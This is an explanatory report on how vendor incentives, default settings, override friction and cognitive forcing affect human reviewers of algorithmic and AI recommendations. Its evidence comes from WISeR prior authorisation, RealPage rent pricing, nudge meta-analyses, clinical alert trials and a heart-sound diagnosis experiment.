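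For WISeR and MultiPlan, the payment terms show only that an incentive existed. The WISeR letters mostly describe late paperwork and unfinished software, which look more like poor preparation than a plan to deny care. Virtix has also made a choice that seems to go against its incentive. CMS lets vendors exempt doctors from review once 90% of their requests succeed, or at a lower rate if the vendor prefers. Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) set the threshold at 80%, although Virtix might have earned a fee on up to a fifth of the exempted doctors' requests. Virtix may have decided that those fees didn't justify reviewing the other four-fifths without a fee.

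The best test would compare the same product under different contracts. EviCore has both flat-rate and risk contracts, so an insurer or regulator could ask for the cut-off and denial rate under each, for the same procedure and similar patients. A persistent gap would be much better evidence than the existence of the fee. This comparison isn't possible between WISeR vendors because all six have the same payment formula.

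### Pressures in the other direction

Bad recommendations can also cost a vendor money. Customers may leave, injured people may sue, and a poor reputation makes the next sale harder. These pressures have affected EviCore. When doctors or employers complain about high denial rates, insurers can ask it to approve more requests, and it adjusts the algorithm to do so. After a 2018 federal audit found that its outdated cancer guidelines had contributed to inappropriate denials for 30 patients, it retrained its staff.

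Legal penalties vary too much to be a reliable deterrent. Practice Fusion settled for far more than it had received for the alerts. But Connecticut fined EviCore, which handles requests for 100 million people, only $16,000 for more than 77 violations in a review of 196 files.

The threat of losing customers disciplines a vendor best when the customer suffers from the vendor's mistakes. A landlord whose apartments stand empty has a reason to question the software that priced them. An insurer may never learn that a scan it didn't pay for was necessary. The patient who needed the scan didn't choose EviCore and can't cancel its contract. Patients and doctors can complain or appeal, but many won't have the time or energy. In WISeR, the vendor is most certain to keep its fee on denials that nobody contests.

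## Check what happens if the reviewer does nothing

A vendor that earns more when reviewers accept its recommendations can get more acceptances without persuading anyone, by making acceptance the outcome when the reviewer does nothing. Auto-accept does this, and so does a rule that approves whatever is left in the queue at a deadline. A milder version is pre-selection, where "accept" is already ticked or the recommended figure is already filled in, and the reviewer only has to press a button.

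Researchers disagree about whether every pre-selected option counts as a default. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in the supplement to *RCTs to Scale*, use the word only for what happens if a person does nothing. They exclude a pre-booked flu-shot appointment, because a patient who ignores it doesn't get the shot. By their definition, auto-accept is a default, but a pre-ticked box that the reviewer must still confirm isn't. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, count any pre-selected option as a default.

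For an auditor, the difference is that pre-selection can only sway a reviewer who is looking at the screen, while auto-accept produces acceptances with no reviewer at all. Organ donation, a well-known example of a default, has the same problem. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison of European countries in which donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law presumes consent. But those registers include people who have never thought about the question, just as an acceptance rate that includes auto-accepted recommendations counts some that no one reviewed.

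### Ease, endorsement and endowment

Jachimowicz and colleagues use an earlier framework in which defaults work through three channels. Ease means keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. Endorsement means people read the default as advice from whoever set it. Endowment means people treat the default as something they already have, so changing it feels like a loss.

The property manager in the RealPage example wants to cut a $2,000 rent to $1,975, but the software recommends $2,050. If $2,050 is already filled in, leaving it there is less work than changing it. It also looks like the rent that the software's makers, and the employer who bought it, think the manager should charge. And $1,975 now looks like giving up $75, though it is only $25 below the current rent.

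To find out which channels matter, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each default in their data probably used each channel. Defaults that relied more on endorsement or endowment had larger effects, while ease made no detectable difference. Effort may still matter, because the ratings were rough and few of the studies made it much harder to leave the default. Chile did make it much harder when it began to require a notarised statement from people who didn't want to be organ donors. Before that, they only had to tick a box.

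In a classic 2001 field study, Madrian and Shea compared employees who had to sign up for a retirement savings plan with employees who were enrolled unless they opted out. Jachimowicz and colleagues report that the second group were 50% more likely to take part. Later research found that much of the benefit is later lost. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) analysed nine retirement plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, partly because employees change jobs and withdraw the money. Among employees whose contributions were also set to rise by default, only 40% accepted the first increase.

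So people do override defaults, at least when the money is theirs and the deduction shows up on their payslip. A reviewer seldom suffers the consequences of a wrong recommendation, and so has less reason to override the default.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. The average effect of a default was 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). Among the yes-or-no choices, the default changed the choices of 27 people in 100 on average. But the results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default backfired. Most of the variation was between studies in the same article, which suggests that details of the design matter a lot.

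The 27-point figure is the difference between opt-out and opt-in defaults. For a reviewer, that would be the difference between a system that accepts a recommendation unless they object and one that rejects it unless they agree. Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded studies that compared a default only with a forced choice, so a buyer can't use their average to predict what would happen if the vendor unticked "accept" and preselected nothing. If a forced choice produces an acceptance rate between those of the two defaults, the change would be smaller than 27 points.

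Other research pools defaults with other "nudges", such as reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with neighbours. Nudges change how a choice is presented without changing the options or financial incentives. Mertens and colleagues combined about 450 effects from more than 200 studies. The corrected version of their paper puts the average effect size at 0.43. The original version gave 0.62 for defaults alone and estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

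Critics replied within months that this average was far too high, because researchers and journals tend to publish studies that find an effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data by combining several statistical models of publication bias, and the average fell to 0.04. If half of people would choose an option anyway, an effect of 0.43 would raise that share to about 71%, and an effect of 0.04 would raise it to about 52%. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and also got averages close to zero.

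*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) used the records of every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government, so no failed trials were left out. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in 26 trials from academic journals.

| Analysis | What it covers | Average before correction | Average after correction for publication bias |
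|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | Nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.08 |
| DellaVigna and Linos, academic trials | Nudges other than defaults | 8.7 points | 3.2 points |
| DellaVigna and Linos, government trials | Nudges other than defaults | 1.4 points | None needed |

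### Why the averages disagree

Small trials explain much of the gap. The typical nudge in the academic sample had 484 people in its treatment group, too few to reliably detect an effect of less than about 6 points. A trial that small tends to reach significance only when its estimate is large, sometimes by luck. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten trials that had no significant result. The government trials typically had 10,006 people per treatment group, enough to detect effects of less than a point. They also relied more on letters and emails, which may work less well than talking to people in person.

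The corrections depend on assumptions too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the effects in Mertens and colleagues' data are positive. The models behind the near-zero averages assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which implies many unpublished negative results. But the data would look the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked very well, and hardly any backfired. Even in the critics' models, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

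An average of such different things may not be worth much anyway. In one cafeteria study in the data, diners ate more when the portions were larger, with an effect size of 3.08. Replication Index attributes this huge number to the way eating was measured. Everyone who cleared their plate got the same score, so there was little variation to divide by. The effect on calories in the whole meal was about 0.80. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022), a post on the research blog Data Colada, objects to the 8.7-point average for similar reasons, including that it combines results that can't be compared.

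### Whether defaults are an exception

Defaults seem to hold up better under this criticism than other nudges. Szaszi and colleagues and Jachimowicz and colleagues both used "trim and fill", a correction that estimates which results are missing from a lopsided set and adds them back. The correction cut the first group's average effect for all nudges to 0.08, but raised the second group's average for defaults from 0.68 to 0.80. This is the best evidence that defaults differ from other nudges, though Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that tests for missing studies can mislead when results vary as much as theirs do.

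The other support is weaker. Maier and colleagues found good evidence against an average effect for nudges that give people information or help them follow through on their plans. Their evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of the choice, a group that includes defaults but also changes in effort and in the range of options. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their scepticism, but they cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so it isn't a second finding.

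The government trials provide almost no evidence about defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left default trials out of both samples. They report in their supplement that adding these trials back makes little difference, but the government sample had only one to add. The nudge units could rarely change a default, whereas a vendor can change one for every customer in a software update.

*Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises a more recent and more pessimistic analysis, which pools 14 earlier meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies. The average effect of nudging was indistinguishable from zero after correction, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which nudges would work. They rated most of the earlier meta-analyses as low or critically low in quality.

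A default probably moves some decisions, but any specific number for an untested product is a guess. A vendor can't use the 1.4-point average to show that its pre-ticked box is harmless, because the trials behind that average excluded defaults. A critic who says the box must have moved 27% of decisions is also overreaching.

### Evidence from doctors

Doctors are a closer match for reviewers than savers and shoppers are, because doctors make expert decisions about other people, through software that can fill in a drug or a dose. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reviews 17 articles, most often about prescribing, especially reducing inappropriate antibiotic use. Changing default settings was one of the two most studied approaches, and it consistently changed what doctors did.

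Expertise evidently doesn't protect people from defaults. But the review counts two different designs as changes of default. One sets what happens if the doctor does nothing, and the other prompts the doctor to make a choice. An auditor would want to know which design produced the results, because prompting a choice is a possible remedy for the problem the first design creates.

The effect on clinicians is also hard to predict. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* pools 37 studies of nudges, including defaults, that aimed to get clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from treatment. On average, the nudges multiplied the odds of a conversation by 4.17. If 20% of patients would have had one anyway, that raises the share to about 51%. But the expected range for a new programme is 8% to 92%. None of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias.

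Success in these studies also means that more clinicians did what the designer wanted. That is probably good for patients if the designer wants fewer unnecessary antibiotics. But Practice Fusion also used alerts to try to change prescribing, and it did so on behalf of an opioid company.

### How far this applies to AI recommendations

Jachimowicz and colleagues finished their literature search in May 2017, well before current AI systems. Recent experiments on AI advice, such as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measure how often people follow the advice but don't isolate the effect of pre-selecting it. So any estimate of that effect for AI recommendations has to come from older studies of other choices.

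Jachimowicz and colleagues found no clear difference between laboratory and field studies, or between choices that mainly benefited the person choosing and choices that mainly benefited someone else. This suggests that the effect would carry over to the review of AI recommendations. But a recommendation is already an endorsement, even when nothing on the screen is ticked, so pre-selecting it probably has less effect than setting a default for a choice that comes with no advice.

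Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them, so a reviewer who knows that the vendor earns a fee for each denial might take a pre-ticked "deny" less seriously. Just telling reviewers that the box is pre-ticked may not weaken its effect. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that nudges work about equally well whether or not people know about them, and that they depend more on whether the person already wanted the option.

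The most relevant evidence for a busy reviewer comes from four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021), one of them on a nationally representative sample. Defaults that favoured the desired action had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial effect or none when they had longer. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, by contrast, reports that nudges work equally well on quick and careful decisions. White and colleagues tested defaults specifically, so their result deserves more weight here, though a short experiment is unlike a working day of several hundred cases.

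If this is right, a deployer can't judge the default separately from the workload. A pre-ticked "accept" might have little effect on a reviewer who has three minutes per case but a large effect on one who has 20 seconds. The deployer could then reduce that effect by hiring more reviewers, without changing the product. A vendor that markets its software as a way to speed up reviews would increase the effect of its defaults.

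### When a default towards acceptance is justified

A vendor can fairly argue that because most of its recommendations are right, a default that discourages overrides will prevent more mistakes than it causes. Whether the default does more good than harm depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a reviewer catches 39% of wrong recommendations and refuses 28% of right ones, the rates in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, and pre-selecting "accept" reduces both rates by a third. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, the reviewer misses six or seven more errors and makes about 89 fewer needless refusals. Pre-selection then does more harm than good only if a missed error is more than about 14 times as harmful as a needless refusal.

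When software pre-selects "accept", a reviewer who does nothing approves the recommendation, even if it is wrong. The harm from approving wrong recommendations might not outweigh the harm from delaying correct ones when the recommendation is a rent that the landlord can correct next week, but it easily could for a cancer scan. A vendor that pre-selects "accept" should be able to say what ratio it assumed between these two harms and who bears each one.

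A similar calculation applies to recommendations that nobody reads. If 5% are wrong, accepting them all does less harm than refusing them all, unless accepting a wrong one does more than 19 times as much harm as refusing a correct one. A system can also hold each recommendation until someone looks at it, which avoids both mistakes but causes delays. When a patient is waiting for treatment, a delay can do as much harm as a refusal.

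The default can differ by outcome. WISeR lets software approve requests but not deny them, and a buyer could likewise allow auto-accept only for recommendations that earn the vendor nothing extra.

### Requiring an active choice

The simplest remedy is to select nothing by default, so that the reviewer has to accept, change or refuse each recommendation before moving on. Researchers call this active choice. It stops inaction from counting as agreement, but a reviewer can still click "accept" every time without reading.

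The evidence for active choice is mixed. DellaVigna and Linos's list of academic trials includes two with "active decisions" in the title. The one on retirement saving had a significant result, and the one on blood donation, by Stutzer, Goette and Zehnder, didn't. Both count how many people did something desirable, so they don't show whether active choice makes reviewers more accurate. In the review of physician studies, the effect of active choice seemed to depend on how the clinic introduced it. It worked in studies that involved medical assistants as well as clinicians.

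At three seconds each, 1,000 extra clicks take only 50 minutes. The reading that each click is supposed to prompt takes much longer. Suppose auto-accept was handling 800 of the 1,000 recommendations, and the deployer turns it off. At three minutes each, the reviewer needs another 40 hours. With an 80% catch rate, no false overrides and ten hours lost per missed error, as before, the extra review saves more time than it takes only if more than about 0.6% of those 800 recommendations are wrong.

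In a stricter version, reviewers record their own answer before they see the recommendation, as the experts in *EduPanel* did. This shows what they thought without the software's influence, but it means doing the work twice, so it suits a random sample or the most serious cases better than a whole queue.

A deployer can measure a default's effect on its own staff by randomly showing some recommendations with "accept" pre-selected and others with nothing selected. The test needs many cases, since the academic trials show that a few hundred per version can miss a difference of several percentage points. A higher acceptance rate on the pre-selected screen would show that the default changes decisions. To learn whether the default makes decisions worse, the deployer also has to know which recommendations were wrong.

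### What to record about each default

An auditor should look at the live system as a reviewer sees it, since the manual may describe settings that the deployer has changed. For each type of recommendation, the record should cover:

- what happens if nobody acts before the deadline
- what is ticked or filled in when the reviewer opens the case, with a screenshot
- whether the vendor or the deployer chose the setting, and who can change it
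- any limits on auto-accept, and how far repeated changes within those limits can add up, as they could with RealPage's weekly limit
- whether the default favours the outcome that earns the vendor more
- how long reviewers typically have for each case
- how many recommendations took effect unopened, and how many a reviewer opened and accepted

If the log marks both of the last two groups as "accepted", nobody can tell later how many decisions a person made. The record also needs a date and a software version, because an update can change a default without anyone at the deployer deciding to.

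## Compare the effort of refusing with the effort of accepting

Even when a screen has no default and the reviewer has to choose, one choice may lead to much more work than the other. Accepting might bring up the next case, while refusing brings up a form. Override friction is the extra time, explanation or exposure that refusing involves compared with accepting. One example is RealPage's rule that managers must justify refusals in writing but not acceptances.

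### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

Friction does most of its harm before the reviewer has found anything wrong. At that point they are deciding whether to check at all, and most checks will turn out to have been unnecessary. A reviewer who considers only their own time and trouble will check a recommendation only if:

q × h × (b − c) > t

As before, q is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, and t is the time a check takes. The chance that a check reveals the error is h. The reviewer's own benefit from correcting it is b, which might be professional pride or not having to deal with a complaint later. Here c is the extra effort of refusing, not the catch rate. Both b and c are in minutes, so a benefit of 20 minutes is one the reviewer would work an extra 20 minutes to get.

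Suppose q is 3%, h is 60%, b is 20 minutes and c is 10 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if it takes less than about 11 seconds. If refusing were as easy as accepting, the limit would double to about 22 seconds.

The reviewer in this example would still refuse any error they noticed, because refusing takes ten minutes and the benefit is worth 20. Reviewers knowingly let errors through only when c is greater than b. If a manager asked this reviewer whether the form had ever stopped them from refusing, they could honestly say no. The form affects the recommendations they never checked, which show up in the log only as a lot of quick approvals.

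The deployer has much more at stake. If a missed error costs it ten hours of later work, as in Lijo's illustration, checking for nearly 11 minutes is worthwhile at the same q and h, about 60 times as long as the reviewer's limit. Removing the form closes very little of that gap. Even with no friction, b would have to be nearly three hours for a three-minute check to be worth the reviewer's time. So a deployer that wants careful checks has to make refusal easy, give reviewers time to check, and treat checking as part of the job.

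As AI systems improve, q falls. When q is 1%, the two limits are about 4 and 7 seconds. The recommendation can also lower h. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced radiologists rated 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 24.8% when it was wrong. If h is 25%, the limit for the ten-minute form is under five seconds.

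This model is crude because it leaves out the sense of duty that leads many reviewers to check recommendations, and the harm of refusing correct ones by mistake. But a deployer can test it by removing the form for a random half of cases. If the form discourages checking, reviewers should refuse more recommendations in that half and spend longer on the ones they accept.

### Extra screens in consumer experiments

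Some of the clearest evidence on friction comes from research on "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Strahilevitz, 2022) describes two experiments that Strahilevitz and Jamie Luguri ran on large samples of American adults. In the first, participants learned that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan that charged a monthly fee after a free trial. In the control group, 11% accepted the plan.

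A second group saw a mild dark pattern. "Accept and continue (recommended)" was already ticked, and the alternative was "Other options" instead of "Decline". Anyone who chose "Other options" then had to select "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history." Acceptance rose to 26%.

A third group began with the same two screens, but people who tried to decline then faced three more screens with information about identity theft and countdown timers. They then saw a prompt on which "No, cancel" counted as accepting, and were finally asked why they had declined. In this group, 42% accepted. More people quit the survey partway through, and if quitting counts as declining, the figures are 25% for the mild version and 37% for the aggressive one. The extra obstacles raised acceptance by 12 to 16 percentage points. Some of the increase may come from confusion rather than effort, since "No, cancel"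 is easy to misread.

About 13% of people shown the aggressive version expressed anger, compared with 6% in each of the other groups, and 11% quit. A reviewer with a queue to clear can't close the page as a consumer can, so some of those who quit might have accepted if they had been at work. But reviewers are paid for their time, so ten seconds of waiting may bother them less.

The second experiment, with 3,777 people, varied the price of the plan. Acceptance was 19.8% at $8.99 a month and 17.3% at $38.99, not a statistically significant difference. In the model, people should put more effort into refusing when more is at stake, but these participants hardly responded to the price. This may be because most of them expected to cancel during the free trial, before paying. Even so, a deployer shouldn't assume reviewers will put up with an awkward refusal process whenever a decision is important.

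Half of the participants also had to say whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third said yes, which counted as accepting, but half of those people didn't realise they had accepted. If a review screen is confusing, some of the acceptances in its log may be similar mistakes. An auditor can check by asking a few reviewers, straight after a decision, what they think they decided.

Less educated participants were more susceptible to the dark patterns, so trained reviewers may be harder to steer than the average consumer. But in the second experiment, the patterns still raised acceptance among people with degrees from 17.8% to 22%.

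### Written reasons and hard stops in medicine

Hospitals and clinics have tested how friction affects experts at work. In these trials, the software often warns against a drug, so a doctor who prescribes the drug anyway is overriding the advice.

*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* describes a pilot trial in which American researchers prompted clinicians to justify antibiotic prescriptions for coughs, colds and other respiratory infections. A clinician who ordered an antibiotic saw a summary of the guidelines and a box for a written reason, which would go into the patient's record for other clinicians to see. If they left the box blank, the record would state that they had given no justification. They didn't have to explain anything if they cancelled the order. The prompt didn't appear for patients whose other illnesses exempted them.

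The design is as one-sided as RealPage's. The plan for the main trial, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, openly describes using "irrational (but predictable)" behaviour to change what clinicians do.

In the pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescribing for illnesses that don't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year. The fall had no significant link to the prompt or to either of the other two measures in the trial. All the clinicians had taken a course on antibiotics and knew they were in a study, and either could have changed their habits. A vendor that compared only the two years could have credited its prompt with the whole drop.

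Meeker and colleagues published the larger follow-up in JAMA in 2016. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that inappropriate prescribing in that study fell by 7.0 percentage points more with the prompt than without it (confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). So requiring a reason can change what experts decide, though by much less than the pilot's before-and-after figures suggest.

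Typing a sentence takes only a few seconds, and clinicians could skip it, so the stronger deterrent was probably that colleagues would see the reason, or see that none was given. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of trials in children, fits this explanation. It found that measures that included accountability and feedback on performance reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools on their own. Anyone estimating c for a review screen should therefore find out who reads the reasons as well as how long they take to write, since a two-line comment that goes to the reviewer's boss can be a bigger deterrent than a page that nobody reads.

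A hard stop goes further and blocks the order. In a trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested something close to a hard stop, an alert that appeared when doctors ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. The alert was very difficult to get past, and it reduced the combined orders. But the trial ended early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, which covers 69 studies of alerts, calls the delays clinically important.

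The advice to avoid that combination was sound for most patients, but the harm came in exceptions that a doctor could recognise and the alert couldn't. A hard stop on refusing an AI recommendation would have the same weakness, because it would block the reviewer in the few cases where they know better, which are the reason for having a reviewer.

Almost all of the 69 studies found that alerts improved prescribing, and most of those that tracked patients' outcomes found that patients benefited too. In one exception, an alert meant to shorten antibiotic courses after heart surgery was followed by a rise in infections. That alert would have looked successful if judged by how often surgeons accepted it.

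Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a milder barrier at a Japanese university hospital, where doctors had to enter a password to override an alert. If entering the password takes ten seconds, it lowers the model's 22-second limit by only a fifth of a second. The password makes an accidental override unlikely while adding almost no effort to a deliberate one.

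### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases for officials to act on. After spending a year requesting documents about the tool, the campaign group Privacy International reported in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance.

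Because of the time limit, an official who later doubts an acceptance may be unable to withdraw it, while one who rejected a recommendation can still accept it. If the two periods differ, the longer one should apply to whichever decision does more harm when it's wrong, which is usually acceptance when the recommendation is to take enforcement action.

Privacy International argues that targets and backlogs could push officials into rubber-stamping recommendations. The Home Office answered that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them and encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones. Its answer appears in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger any action by itself, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework system.

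That last point could reverse the comparison. If entering the action takes five minutes and explaining a rejection takes two, then accepting is more work, and c is negative. An auditor who timed only the screen with the two buttons would reach the wrong conclusion. The timing should include everything the reviewer has to do, including work in other systems. Even when accepting takes more work, entering the action is a clerical task that gives the reviewer another chance to notice a mistake but no particular reason to look for one.

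The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says IPIC only suggests which case an official should deal with next, and never whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention deportations, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens living in the UK. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description, but it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, and it didn't test how carefully officials review recommendations. The dispute has produced no figures on how often officials reject its recommendations, so the effect of the required explanation is unknown.

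The Home Office's IPIC tool was still in use in October 2026, according to Chiusi (2026) in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the Open Rights Group. The Home Office developed the tool's rules internally, so no outside company gains when officials accept a recommendation. IPIC is therefore a reason not to treat the extra effort of rejecting a recommendation as proof of a vendor's bad faith. Designers may ask for reasons only for rejections because they see acceptance as normal, or because they want to learn where the tool goes wrong.

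### The case for making refusal harder

A vendor can defend friction on two grounds. Asking reviewers for their reasons creates a record that helps the vendor fix the system and the deployer answer complaints. A little effort also discourages careless overrides, which are a real problem. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey point out in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse.

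How much effort is justified depends on how sure a reviewer ought to be before refusing. A reviewer who thinks a recommendation has a probability p of being wrong will refuse it if p × b is greater than c. If b is 20 minutes, they will refuse only when p is above 50% if the form takes ten minutes, but whenever p is above 10% if it takes two.

The deployer would want a refusal whenever the level of doubt, p, is greater than K ÷ (K + L), where L is the harm from a missed error and K is the harm from a needless refusal. If a missed error wastes ten hours and a needless refusal wastes one, the threshold is about 9%. A form that takes just under two minutes would give the reviewer the same threshold. The ten-minute form would match the deployer's threshold only if the two mistakes were equally harmful.

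So some friction can improve decisions, but the right amount falls as missed errors become more serious. A long form is hardest to defend for decisions like medical treatment, where a needless refusal may lead to a second opinion but a missed error can injure someone. Friction also weakens review most among the people who were already reviewing least, because a reviewer who cares a great deal about mistakes has a high b and will fill in the form, while a tired or indifferent colleague won't.

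A deployer can avoid this side effect and still get a record by asking for reasons on a random sample of decisions, both acceptances and refusals. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 recommendations and refuses 40. Explaining every refusal at ten minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes. Explaining one in 25 of all decisions takes the same time, but refusing then takes no more effort than accepting. However, only one or two of the 40 refusals would come with a reason, and refusals are the most useful cases for improving the system. The deployer could fill that gap by also requiring reviewers to pick a reason from a short list for every refusal, which would take a few seconds each time.

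Strahilevitz proposes a "symmetry principle" for consumer websites. If people who decline an offer see an "Are you sure?" prompt, people who accept should see one too. He notes that American regulators already apply the idea in some areas. In a 2021 statement, the Federal Trade Commission required companies that turn free trials into paid subscriptions to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up.

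He makes an exception that lets designers obstruct options few consumers would want. That exception can't apply to human review. If 97% of recommendations are right, good reviewers will rarely want to refuse, so a vendor could use the exception to justify almost any obstacle to refusing, even though the purpose of the review is to catch the other 3%. A better rule for buyers is that refusing may take more effort than accepting only if the vendor can explain what the extra effort is for and how much of it the relative harms justify.

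### Permission to make small changes

A vendor can also raise acceptance by making one kind of disagreement very easy. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much people who chose the model could change its predictions.

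| Permitted change to the model's predictions | Chose the model, first study (288 people) | Chose the model, second study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | Not tested |

People were far more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions by two percentiles, even though two percentiles is tiny next to its typical error. Letting them adjust by ten made hardly any further difference. Those who could adjust by two didn't use the full allowance, moving predictions by 1.33 percentiles on average.

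The extra acceptance helped in this task because the model predicted better than most participants did. People who could adjust its predictions made smaller errors and earned more money. A third study found that people who had adjusted the predictions were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model was better than they were.

The same finding means that reviewers' satisfaction with the process is weak evidence that they have enough control. Suppose software recommends a rent of $2,050 when the right figure is $1,800, and lets the manager change it by up to 2% without giving a reason. The manager can lower the rent to $2,009 and may feel that they have exercised judgment, but the tenant still pays about $200 too much. If the acceptance rate counts anything within 2% as accepted, it also hides the manager's correction. An auditor should therefore find out how large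 a change a reviewer can make before the software demands extra effort, and compare that with the size of the system's typical errors.

The experiment differs from a working review because most participants chose once, before they began, whether to use the model for all 20 predictions, while a reviewer decides case by case. The first study also had a group who saw each of the model's predictions and could change them as much as they liked, which is closer to a reviewer's position. Even with that freedom, their predictions were 8.2 percentiles away from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who predicted without seeing the model's figures.

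### Making acceptance harder

If making it harder to refuse a recommendation discourages checks, a deployer might encourage them by making it harder to accept one. The best-known method, used in *EduPanel*, is to have reviewers give their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this and similar techniques "cognitive forcing". These techniques make a check compulsory, so reviewers must do it even when they have little to gain. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, and the idea has been popular since.

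A trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 is less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 people classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before classifying each recording. The other half classified the recording, saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer.

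The researchers scripted the AI's recommendations to get steadily worse. They were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken. Nobody warned the participants, who had read at the start that the AI was 96% accurate.

Their accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer didn't help overall, and in the last block the group that did so got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these figures are also the share of the AI's errors that people caught, and guessing would have scored 50%.

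The participants could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, the accuracy of those first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks. These participants often answered correctly on their own and then switched to the AI's wrong answer.

Switching may have been reasonable, given what they had read. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree, the doctor should expect the AI to be right six times out of seven. Committing to an answer first doesn't change that calculation. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to question themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their own answers fell before their trust in the system did. Afterwards,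 only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, though 18 reported it when asked directly about changes in the system.

With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in a block, the gap in the trial's last block comes to little more than one recording per person. The blocks always came in the same order, and few real systems collapse so quickly or completely. The trial is good evidence that forcing an independent view isn't a dependable remedy, but weak evidence that it does harm. The participants also had no time pressure and no other patients, so results could be worse on a busy ward. The better results in *EduPanel* may be partly because the experts were told to verify the AI's scores.

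The heart-sound trial also shows that review can fail in two ways. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone, so accepting every recommendation would have been better. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it. To tell which problem it has, a deployer needs to know the AI's current accuracy, and it can't rely on the vendor's pre-sale figure for that.

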